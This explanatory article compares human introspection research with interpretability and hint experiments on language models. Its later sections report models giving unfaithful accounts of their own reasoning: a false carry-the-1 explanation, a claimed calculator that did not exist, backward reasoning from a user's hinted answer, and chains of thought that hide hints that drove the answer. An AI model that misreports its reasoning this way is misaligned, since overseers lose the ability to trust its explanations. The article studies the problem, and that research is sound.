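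When the experimenter suggested that the word pairs had affected them, about a third of the students agreed that they probably had. To test whether this was real awareness, Nisbett and Wilson divided the number of students who reported an influence by the estimated number who had been influenced. The ratio ranged from 0 to 244% across the eight answers, so in some cases far more students reported an influence than had probably been influenced.

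People also named causes that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the passage, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had added to the impact.

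These experiments don't measure how often people are wrong about their own thinking in everyday life, because Nisbett and Wilson picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They admit that they picked badly, since most of the factors they expected to matter had no effect, and many that they expected to be irrelevant mattered.

### Observers who guess the same causes

If people work out their reasons from general ideas about what causes what, someone who wasn't there should be able to give the same reasons. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with a fictitious application to work as a counsellor at a crisis centre. They varied five facts: whether the applicant was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and had been in a serious car accident, and whether the participant expected to meet the applicant. Participants read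 the file, rated the applicant in four ways, and said how each fact had affected each rating. Observers, who never saw the file, said how such facts would affect their ratings.

The true effect of a fact is the difference in average rating between participants who read it and participants who didn't. The table gives correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.

| Rating | Participants' reports and observers' guesses | Participants' reports and true effects |
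|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Participants knew what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but observers' guesses were just as accurate, correlating 0.98 with the true effects, because it is common knowledge that a strong academic record suggests intelligence. For the other three ratings, participants were almost completely wrong, and observers made much the same mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a test for privileged access, in which a correct report counts as awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

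Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, objected that similarity between participants' and observers' answers is a confounded measure. Two people can reach the same answer in different ways. A participant may remember being impressed by the academic record, while an observer infers that it would be impressive. The 0.99 correlation for intelligence is therefore weak evidence against introspection. The shared mistakes about liking are better evidence, since someone who could observe the true causes should not have made them. But each correlation compares averages for only five facts, so the low figures are imprecise, and an average can hide individuals who did know what had influenced them.

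### Whether people know the process or only its results

Nisbett and Wilson held that people have access to the products of thought, such as judgements, plans, sensations and intermediate results, but perhaps not to the processes that lead to them. When they asked an acquaintance how he had remembered his mother's maiden name, he said that he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. They considered this an intermediate result that did not explain how he had remembered his uncle's name.

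By that standard, no list of intermediate results would count as a report of a process, even though such a list is often what people want when they ask how someone got an answer. "I added the digits and got 18" describes an operation and its result, and it can be true even if the speaker has no idea how they know that 4 plus 3 is 7.

*Telling More Than We Can Know* also discusses a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. One solution was to attach a weight to a cord and swing it like a pendulum. After people had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set a cord swinging, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third reported the hint, even under persistent questioning. Some people saw a useless hint before the real one, a weight twirling on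 a cord. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply, argues that sceptics have drawn the wrong conclusion from the stocking study. It objects that they test whether people know the psychological causes of a decision, when the proper target of introspection is the process of deciding. A shopper could be aware of comparing the stockings and choosing a pair without knowing why the right-hand pair appealed to her. The paper also objects that sceptics treat reasoning about a decision, or looking back on it, as introspection.

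This is a fair defence of introspection, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know what influenced the choice. Position influenced many of the choices, and the shoppers' denials were false whatever faculty produced them. If introspection doesn't extend to causes, people who answer "Why did you choose that?" must rely on something else.

### Thinking aloud and looking back

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that the accuracy of a report depends on what the person was attending to and when the experimenter asked. In their model, whatever a person attends to enters short-term memory, which holds only a few items at a time. People can put these items into words directly. Some of the items also pass into long-term memory, but later recall can be incomplete and is sometimes wrong. A person asked about something that never entered short-term memory can only infer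 the answer.

For example, when someone multiplies 17 by 45 in their head, their short-term memory might contain the 7, the carried 3, the first intermediate product 315, and finally 765 at different moments. They can report all of these if they are thinking aloud. But an adult adding 3 and 4 retrieves the 7 from long-term memory in one step, so they have no intermediate result to report. With practice, people do more tasks this way, as Anderson's ACT theory also holds.

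Ericsson and Simon distinguish thinking aloud from explaining. A person who says "carry the 3" is voicing something already in mind. Asking the person for reasons makes them produce information the task didn't require, which can change how they do the task.

Ericsson and Simon thought most of the studies in Nisbett and Wilson's review had asked for information that participants never had. The position effect in the stocking study is an example, because it is a pattern across 52 people and no shopper could remember what she would have chosen if the stockings had been in another order. Ericsson and Simon also blamed delays between the behaviour and the question. This explanation is less convincing for the stocking study, where interviewers asked for reasons as soon as people announced their choice.

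They also reinterpreted Maier's experiment. Only the people who described the solution as arriving in a single step failed to report the hint. They suggested that seeing the cord move may have led to the solution so quickly that the hint left short-term memory before anyone could report it. This doesn't explain why the people who saw both hints credited the useless one.

People's reports during a task can be highly consistent with what they do. In a card-sorting experiment by Don Dulany and Daniel O'Connell, on each trial participants stated the rule they were following. They put the card where their rule required on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. This consistency is good evidence that the rules guided the sorting, although a person could also decide where to put a card first and then state a rule to match.

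Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, tested whether thinking aloud changes the thinking. They gave 24 students four kinds of problem and compared their accuracy when working silently and when thinking aloud. Talking lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points when students added three three-digit numbers in their heads, which already puts a heavy load on short-term memory. It raised accuracy by 20 points when they chose between two gambles, although under Ericsson and Simon's conditions talking should have had no effect on this task. For anagrams and visual puzzles, the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant.

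Thinking aloud can therefore give an accurate report of a process that would have gone differently in silence. Russo and his colleagues also asked students to solve problems silently and report their thoughts immediately afterwards. They found substantial forgetting or fabrication in all four tasks, though they judged these reports against what students said while thinking aloud, which is itself an imperfect standard. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000), a later study of decision making, found that thinking aloud produced more remarks than reporting afterwards and told the researchers more about the steps leading to a decision.

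A language model's chain of thought resembles thinking aloud, but Ericsson and Simon's argument doesn't automatically apply to models, because it depends on people speaking from the same short-term memory they use for the task.

### Reasons for a choice that someone did not make

In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked them to explain their choice. On three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

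Participants noticed the swap immediately on only 13% of these trials. Including people who later said that something had seemed wrong, the figure was at most 26%. On the remaining trials, roughly three in four, people accepted the face they had rejected, and many readily explained why they had preferred it. One man said that he liked earrings, although the woman he had actually chosen wasn't wearing any. Johansson and Hall called the effect choice blindness. They found that the reasons people gave for swapped choices were about as emotional, specific and certain as the reasons they gave for real ones.

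The man's remark about earrings cannot be a true report of why he chose, because the face he chose had none. Other explanations were less clear-cut, since someone who praised a smile may have had a general liking for smiles that also affected the original choice. The experiment shows that people can give a fluent, confident and detailed explanation that isn't based on a memory of the choice, so those qualities are poor evidence that a report is grounded. It does not prove that people invent their reasons when no one has swapped the photographs.

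Participants who could look at the faces for as long as they liked noticed more swaps than those who had only two or five seconds. In 2010, Hall, Johansson and colleagues offered shoppers samples of jam and tea, then secretly switched the samples before a second tasting. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. In a 2012 survey, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg reversed two of each person's answers to moral questions, and 69% of respondents missed at least one reversal. Many argued for the opposite of what they had just said.

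### Measuring the weights behind a choice

People are much better at reporting what influenced them when they can see the possible influences. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or between two films. Each option came with a table of nine attributes, such as a home's size, the quality of its kitchen and the amount of traffic nearby. Participants then reported how much each attribute had mattered to them and what method they had used to choose.

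To work out what participants had really done, Morris and colleagues fitted mathematical models to their choices. In the fullest method, the value of an option is a weighted sum:

V = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₉a₉

where a₁ to a₉ are the option's scores on the nine attributes and w₁ to w₉ are the weights the person gives them. The models also allowed for three shortcuts. People could decide on a single attribute, give equal weight to all the attributes they considered, or look only at which option was better on each attribute and ignore by how much. These combine into six possible methods, including the full weighted sum.

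The methods sometimes lead to different choices. Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen 0.20. Home A scores 0.6 for size and 0.1 for its kitchen, and home B scores 0.5 and 0.9. The weighted sum is 0.47 for A and 0.555 for B, so a person who uses it chooses B, while a person who decides on size alone chooses A. With 100 choices, researchers can use such differences to fit a model and find which method and weights best match the choices.

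The average correlation between a participant's reported and fitted weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. About half of the participants in the home studies had used only one attribute, which is easy to report. Excluding them lowered the averages only to 0.75 and 0.82. Fewer participants in the film study had used only one attribute, and excluding them lowered the average to 0.52. Participants were less accurate about their method of choosing. Between 35% and 47% identified it completely correctly, compared with 17% expected from guessing.

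Morris and colleagues also used a more demanding observer test than Nisbett and Bellows had. Each observer saw all 100 of one participant's choices and earned more money for a more accurate account of how that person had chosen. Participants had no such incentive but still did better. The average correlation for weights was higher for participants than for observers, by 0.17 in the study of homes and 0.25 in the study of films. Participants were also more likely to identify the whole method correctly.

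This is evidence of privileged access, since the observers saw the same options and choices. But it doesn't show where the participants' advantage came from. A participant might know from experience that she hates small homes and infer that size mattered. Morris and colleagues think this probably isn't the full explanation, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers demographically similar to their participant did no better than other observers.

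Morris and colleagues described the home studies to 147 decision scientists, who underestimated the weight correlation. Their average prediction was 0.44, only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted more. They were almost exactly right about the share of people who would report the method correctly, predicting 36% on average.

But the conditions favoured accurate reports. Participants had instructions to pay attention to how they were choosing, and the table listed every attribute they would later assess. The options appeared in random order, and no one asked participants whether an option's position had influenced them. A person could report perfectly how much weight they gave to kitchen quality in this experiment and still deny that position affected their choice in a shop.

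### Which reports people get right

People are most accurate about what influenced them when they noticed the factor and it is a plausible cause. They are poor at recognising influences that seem irrelevant to the decision. Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when others are present. They asked their participants in every way they could think of whether the other people had affected them, but the participants persistently denied it.

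Newer evidence is more favourable to the view that people can report how heavily they weigh different kinds of information. Nisbett and Wilson cite a 1971 review of studies in which clinical psychologists and stockbrokers stated these weights. All the studies that allowed a comparison between the stated weights and weights fitted to the participants' judgements found serious discrepancies, although almost all also found some correspondence. Morris and colleagues point out that early researchers assumed everyone used a full weighted sum. Only 40% of participants in their own studies did, so the older methods probably underestimated people's accuracy. Their results support the view that people can accurately report weights for attributes they have in front of them, but do not show how well people would do when choosing a home they have walked through.

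People can report the steps of a task well if they describe them as they go and the steps are slow enough to attend to. They are worse at describing their general method afterwards, and worse still once practice has made the steps automatic. People can often name an intermediate result they represented internally, such as the 315 in the multiplication. These experiments provide little evidence about whether such reports are true, because none measured the representation itself. Morris and colleagues doubt that people could report finer details, such as how evidence for each option builds up until they decide.

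Experimenters testing any system should copy this research by asking for a report during the task or immediately after it. They should also compare performance with and without the report, as Russo and his colleagues did, in case reporting changes the process.

A test also needs an observer who sees the system's inputs and outputs. Nisbett and Wilson suggested other controls for general knowledge, such as asking stockbrokers for their weights before they see the stocks, or asking what weights an average stockbroker would use. If those answers predict a stockbroker's actual weights as well as the report made afterwards does, that report is not evidence of introspection.

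Finally, the experimenter needs to establish the true process without relying on the report. Fitting a model to a person's choices reveals that process only to the extent that the model matches the person, and Morris and colleagues had to assume that each participant's weights stayed the same. They suggest changing how people choose in hard-to-predict ways, for instance with subtle visual cues, and then asking what changed. Plunkett and colleagues were able to go further with language models by training them to choose according to random weights, which no general theory of how people choose would predict.

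## Comparisons with circuits traced inside a model

Psychologists usually have to infer how people reached a decision from the decisions themselves. With a language model, researchers can look for the steps inside the network and compare them with the model's account. In March 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published two papers that did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

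### How researchers make an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps that led a model to one token of its output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to make one.

In each layer of a language model, attention moves information between tokens and a block of artificial neurons processes the information at each token. Single neurons are hard to interpret because they typically respond to many unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for the neuron blocks that is easier to interpret, made up of about 30 million units called features. They trained it to reproduce the output of the original neurons while keeping as few features active as possible. On average, about 235 features are active at each token. A researcher can often tell what a feature represents by reading the passages of text that activate it.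 Some features respond to a single word and others to a concept, such as Texas.

The remaining steps apply to one prompt at a time:

1. The researchers run the prompt with the substitute in place of the neurons, but keep attention as it was in the original model. Wherever the substitute's output differs from that of the neurons, they add the difference back as an "error node", which they cannot interpret. The corrected version then gives exactly the same output as the original.
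2. They calculate the links between features. The link from feature s to a later feature t has strength aₛ × wₛₜ, where aₛ is the activation of s and wₛₜ is the weight of the connection. The links into t add up to the total input that determines whether t becomes active.
3. They remove features and links that have little influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of features to a tenth, and the graph then explains about 20% less of the model's behaviour.
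4. They label the remaining features and group those with similar roles by hand.
5. They check the graph by intervening in the original model. If they suppress a group of features, later features and the output should change as the graph predicts.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which help activate features for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so the Texas step was part of how it reached its answer. The graph also links Dallas directly to Austin. If the model reported that it first worked out the state and then recalled the capital, the report would be true but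 incomplete.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In the graph for "36+59=", one path estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. A second path finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature that works like an entry in an addition table, which then activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

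Interventions broadly confirmed this. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 plus 6 would suggest, and they caution against reading too much into the exact digits. Lindsey and colleagues found the same table entry active when the model predicted the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* as 1995 (1959 + 36). Replacing that entry with the one for 9 plus 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

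Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model in conversation for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it said it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9. They traced the answer 95 in this conversation and found the same features as before, so the model had not switched to the schoolbook method when asked in ordinary English.

The reply is a sound semantic explanation:

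36 + 59 = (30 + 50) + (6 + 9) = 80 + 15 = 95

The model's explanation is false as a report of its procedure, though part of it is close to the truth, since the model did combine the last digits. Nothing in the graph corresponds to carrying the 1 or to adding 3, 5 and 1. The answer of 98 does not rule out carrying, because the schoolbook method also gives 98 for 39 + 59. Another intervention provides better evidence against carrying. In the schoolbook method, the tens digit depends on the carry from the ones, so disrupting the ones should also disrupt the tens. But when Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the path for the last digit, the features for a sum near 92 stayed mostly intact.

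Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two separate learning processes, neither of which requires the explanation to match the circuit. The model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, which describe carrying. It learns to add because training adjusts its weights to make correct answers more likely, which favours any circuit that produces the right number, even one that nobody has described.

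This argument explains how a false report can arise, but it does not imply that models can never learn to give true ones. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), suggests that some failures may come from the way developers currently train and question models. The argument is also still a hypothesis, because Lindsey and colleagues traced how the model produced the answer 95, not how it produced the words about carrying. Their graph can therefore contradict the report without showing what produced it.

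Eftekharizadeh (*What Would Falsify It?*, 2026) investigated whether a model's later explanation draws on the computation behind its answer. The models answered multiple-choice questions after reading that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This hint strongly influenced their answers, but their explanations rarely mentioned it. A model could still use the hint while writing an explanation that leaves it out, so Eftekharizadeh looked for a pattern in the activations that encoded the expert's choice, and altered that pattern.

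In one model, the pattern predicted the expert's choice very well, and altering it changed the probabilities of the words in the explanation. But Eftekharizadeh also scrambled the labels recording which option the expert had chosen and fitted a new pattern in the same way. Altering that pattern produced 61–76% of the original effect, so most of the effect did not depend on what the expert had chosen. One other model passed this kind of check on one measure, but the alterations differed in size, so the result is hard to interpret. The experiments do not show whether the explanations drew on the original cause. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes a related test, which measures how far a self-description and the behaviour it describes depend on the same parts of the network.

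### Stated reasoning that matches the computation

Lindsey and colleagues also compared graphs with chains of thought. In one problem, the model had to find the square root of 0.64. The graph showed that it reached its result by computing the square root of 64, as its chain of thought stated. The user had suggested an answer, but changing the suggestion did not change the result.

In another problem, the model needed the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot work out directly. It claimed to have used a calculator, but it had none. The graph showed no sign of any calculation, and Lindsey and colleagues think the model was probably guessing, though they cannot rule out a calculation that their method missed. For example, the model could have favoured certain digits because cosines of random numbers are most often close to 1 or −1.

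They then gave the model the same problem with a hint that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The problem required finding the cosine of 23,423 radians and then multiplying it by 5. According to the graph, the model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, and presented this as the cosine, which is actually about 0.755. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers suggested other answers, the model's reasoning consistently ended at those instead.

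The model did better on a medical case. Lindsey and colleagues described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. They asked the model which one other symptom to check for. It answered "visual disturbances", then said that the case strongly suggested pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

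The prompt did not mention pre-eclampsia, but features for it were active before the model answered. Their strongest input came from the features for pregnancy, followed by those for blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a symptom of gallbladder and bile-duct disorders, which the model had also represented as a possible diagnosis. The diagnosis in its rationale was therefore one of the causes of its answer.

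This true report is compatible with the view that models learn to explain by imitation. Medical texts say that visual disturbances are a warning sign of pre-eclampsia, and the model also reached its answer by way of pre-eclampsia. Imitating people gives a true report only when the model does the task in roughly the way people describe. Poetry is another task where a humanlike account could be true. Lindsey and colleagues found that in about half of the poems they examined, the model had activated features for possible rhyming words before it started the line. In those cases, a report that it had thought of the rhyme first would be true.

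The medical rationale could also be true without being grounded, because a model that picked the same question for another reason might have given the same textbook rationale. An experimenter could test this by suppressing the pre-eclampsia features while the model chooses its question and checking whether the rationale changes along with the question. Lindsey and colleagues report only the change in the question.

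In another of their medical examples, the researchers could not tell from the graph whether the model's rationale was faithful. A man had fatigue, shortness of breath and swollen ankles, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. It explained that chest pain would raise suspicion of an acute, possibly life-threatening heart condition. Features for such a condition contributed to the answer, but it was unclear whether the danger to life had influenced the choice or the model had compared how likely chest pain was under different diagnoses.

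### What the graphs leave out

The published cases were selected from the successful ones. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. So the cases cannot show how often Claude 3.5 Haiku's reports are false. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) adds that understanding a circuit took a few hours of human work, even for prompts of tens of words.

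The substitute network is also imperfect. Ameisen and colleagues found that it reproduced the output of the neurons in Claude 3.5 Haiku with an average error of about 22%. Without error correction, their substitute for a smaller research model predicted the same next token as the original only half the time, on prompts that excluded the easiest predictions. Even a substitute that reproduces the output perfectly could do so by a different mechanism. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the substitute and in the original model, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged over further layers.

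The graphs also do not explain where the model attends, which they treat as fixed. When the model correctly chose 1945 from three possible dates for the end of the Second World War, the graph traced its answer "B" to a feature that marks the correct option. It did not show how the model identified that option, because that depended on where the model attended. For the same reason, the graphs cannot explain why the model used the hint in the cosine problem.

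These gaps affect some of the comparisons more than others. The evidence that the model used pre-eclampsia, or the hint of 4, comes from interventions that changed the original model's output. The only evidence that it did no calculation for the cosine is that the graph contained none, and an error node could hide one. The claim that it didn't carry the 1 falls in between, because it rests partly on the absence of carrying from the graph and partly on the intervention that left the estimate near 92 intact.

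Others have since tested and extended the method. Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpreting neural networks, largely confirmed in *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* that the method finds real structure, but also found hints that the substitute may divide up a computation differently from the original model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces circuits through a model's own neurons, so it needs no substitute. The interpretability website Neuronpedia hosts replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other groups. A later tool on the site adds attention to the graphs.

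### Other accounts of how models add

Studies of other models describe addition differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, which combines a number's size with its position on several circles. On a circle with period T, the number a sits at the angle 2πa/T, so a model can add two numbers by adding their angles:

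2πa/T + 2πb/T = 2π(a + b)/T

On a circle with period 10, for example, 36 is six tenths of the way round and 59 is nine tenths. Adding them gives one and a half turns, which ends at the position of 5. On a circle with period 100, they add up to 95 hundredths of a turn. No step corresponds to a carry. Ameisen and colleagues see their features as more and less precise versions of this method, but some, such as a feature for sums that start with 9, do not fit it.

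Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a single addition module in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model. The module works with remainders on division by 2, 5, 10 and 100, and the model also uses it for days and months. To find the month six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. The researchers could change the month the model named by changing the module's output, but they had to make the signal many times stronger than it naturally is.

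In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found separate groups of neurons for the ones, tens and hundreds digits in models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families. In one example, they ran a model on 347 + 231, which is 578, and replaced the activations of its ones-digit neurons with those from a run on 261 + 512, which is 773. The answer changed to 573. For addition in Llama 3 8B, such swaps produced exactly the intended answer in 51% of cases for the ones digit, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. None of the sums in these experiments involved carrying.

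Two studies found signs that models carry when they add. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) used probes, simple classifiers that try to read a value from a model's activations, and detected digit sums and carries in an orderly sequence through the layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) concludes that Qwen3-4B works out the digit sum and the carry at the same time. "I carried the 1" may therefore be partly true of some models, even if they do not work through the columns in order.

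The table applies four of these accounts to the report that Claude 3.5 Haiku gave about 36 + 59.

| Analysis | "I added the ones" | "I carried the 1" |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Roughly true: the model looked up the last digit of 6 + 9 | No carry found |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | True only of the circle with period 10 | No carry needed |
| Goodfire | True only of the remainder on division by 10 | No carry needed |
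| Baeumel and colleagues | True | Not tested in the main experiments |

Differences between models cannot fully explain the disagreement, because several of the studies examined Llama 3 8B or closely related models. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) also studied Llama 3 8B, and their results fit the "bag of heuristics" that Nikankin and colleagues described. They found a group of neurons that contribute to arithmetic in equations, word problems and Python code. When the model got a sum right in one format and wrong in another, copying these neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the errors.

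A model's report and a traced circuit may describe the same computation at different levels of detail. For example, a set of neurons for the ones digit could work by tracking remainders on division by 10. "It combined the last digits" would then be true in both accounts, and whether it is a good enough answer would depend on which of Marr's levels the user has in mind. But if the model reports working through the columns from right to left and carrying between them, describing the computation in less detail does not make that report true, because it makes a definite claim about the order of the steps and what each step depends on.

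The models may also combine several methods. Lindsey and colleagues found mechanisms working in parallel on almost every prompt they examined. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), Queloz and Beckmann argue that this makes it risky to apply to models the rule of thumb that someone who can explain a task well can probably also do it well, although the rule works well for people. The mechanisms that let a model explain addition well may not be the ones it uses to add.

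### Evidence from newer models

Claude 3.5 Haiku is now several generations old, and direct repeats of the 36 + 59 question on newer models are hard to find. The closest study, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026), examined three versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct from successive stages of its training, using sums of two-, four- and six-digit numbers.

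Probes could read the carries from the activations, but Dalton could not show that the model used them. Dalton chose pairs of sums where a given column received a carry in only one of the two. Swapping the carry should have changed only one digit of the answer. Dalton first used a method that learns which part of the activations to swap. On 64 test pairs, these swaps produced the predicted answer 1.6% of the time in the earliest version of the model and 12.5% in the final one. Copying whole activations from one run to the other never produced the predicted answer. This does not prove that the model does not use the carry, because it may spread the carry over many places or encode it in a way these methods could not isolate.

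The written reasoning gave clearer results. Dalton blocked the model from attending to particular statements in its own chain of thought and measured how much its later predictions changed. In the final version of the model, blocking statements about carries had a larger effect than blocking randomly chosen ones. So when a model writes out column addition before answering, "carry the 1" can be part of the procedure, because later steps depend on those words. By contrast, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote about carrying only after it had answered 95.

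## Experiments that plant a known cause

Tracing a circuit takes hours of work for one short prompt and often fails. A faster way to check whether a model reports a particular influence is to add it to the question. If the sentence "an expert thinks the answer is C" makes a model more likely to choose C, that sentence is one of the causes of its answers, and a complete account of what influenced them must mention it. Nisbett and Wilson did something similar with people, using word pairs and detergents. A person remembers having answered a question before, but an experimenter can run a model on the same question with and without the extra sentence.

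### One question, with and without a hint

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 openly available models this way. Suppose the question is which of these numbers is divisible by 9: (A) 4,373, (B) 4,374, (C) 4,375 or (D) 4,376.

1. The model answers the question as it stands and chooses B.
2. Young picks one of the wrong options at random, say C, and runs the model again with a hint in front of the question. The hint is that a Stanford professor who is an expert in the subject believes the answer is C.
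3. If the model now chooses C, Young counts the hint as having influenced the answer. If it still chooses B, or switches to D, Young leaves the run out.
4. Another language model acts as a judge. It reads the reasoning text from the run with the hint and decides whether that text relies on the hint to reach the answer.

Suppose the reasoning text says that the digits of 4,375 add up to 18. This is false as a semantic explanation, since they add up to 19. The text also fails as a procedural report because it omits the professor's hint, without which the model would have chosen B. The hint names a wrong option because, if it had named B, the correct one, the model might well have chosen B anyway.

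A single switch does not prove that the hint caused it, since a model may answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Over many questions, researchers can measure the effect of a hint as

effect = P(answer = X | hint) − P(answer = X | no hint)

where X is the wrong option that the hint names. In the experiments by Eftekharizadeh, three models chose X about 22% of the time without any hint, so leaving out the second term would have exaggerated the effect considerably.

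### How often reasoning models mention the hint

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). Their hints included an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and examples in which the position of the correct option followed a pattern. The hints changed models' answers on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks, but the models' chains of thought did not mention the hints.

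In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. After further training that rewarded answers exploiting hints, a model learned to use the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

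Young used the same six kinds of hint on 498 questions. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size made little difference. Two 32-billion-parameter models, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

The rates depend heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young tried a second method, which counted any chain of thought containing telltale words, such as "professor", as an acknowledgement and passed the rest to a panel of three judge models. The table compares the two methods for the five text hints. The sixth hint only moved the wrong option to first place and rarely changed an answer.

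| Hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged, single judge | Acknowledged, keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose X in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes the answer is X | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the question list X as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects X | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission says X | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

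The professor's opinion has the highest acknowledgement rate by the keyword method and the second lowest by the stricter one. A model can write that a professor favours C, go through the options, and present C as its own conclusion. The keyword method counts this as an acknowledgement, even though the model did not write that the professor's opinion decided its answer. The stricter method comes closer to measuring whether the model reports why it chose C.

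Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had found. To explain the difference, Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judge applied a broader standard. Each rate therefore describes a model with a particular set of hints and a particular judge. The content of a hint matters too. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

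Some chains of thought that don't mention the hint may also be correct to leave it out. The answer changed in only 650 of the 5,976 runs with the hint about an earlier conversation, or 11%. If a few per cent of answers would have switched to X without it, some of those 650 changes were not due to the hint. The same problem arose with the students who named Tide, about half of whom would probably have named it without the word pair.

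### Reasoning text that affects the answer

A chain of thought can help produce an answer as well as report how the model reached it. Tamera Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested how much Claude models' answers depend on their chains of thought by cutting the chains short, inserting mistakes and paraphrasing them. The effect on the answers differed greatly from task to task.

A hint can therefore reach the answer by two routes. It may influence the answer directly, or it may change the reasoning text, which then changes the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, measured the two routes separately. They took chains of thought written with and without the hint and combined them with the question in its original and hinted forms:

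direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

Here x is the original question, x_h is the question with the hint, c and c_h are the chains of thought the model wrote for them, and p is the probability of the option the hint names. For the indirect effect, the model is given the chain of thought it wrote after reading the professor's opinion, but not the opinion itself. Suppose the hint names option C, which has a probability of 5% with the original question and chain. If this rises to 30% when only the question changes and to 40% when only the chain changes, the direct effect is 25 percentage points and the indirect effect is 35.

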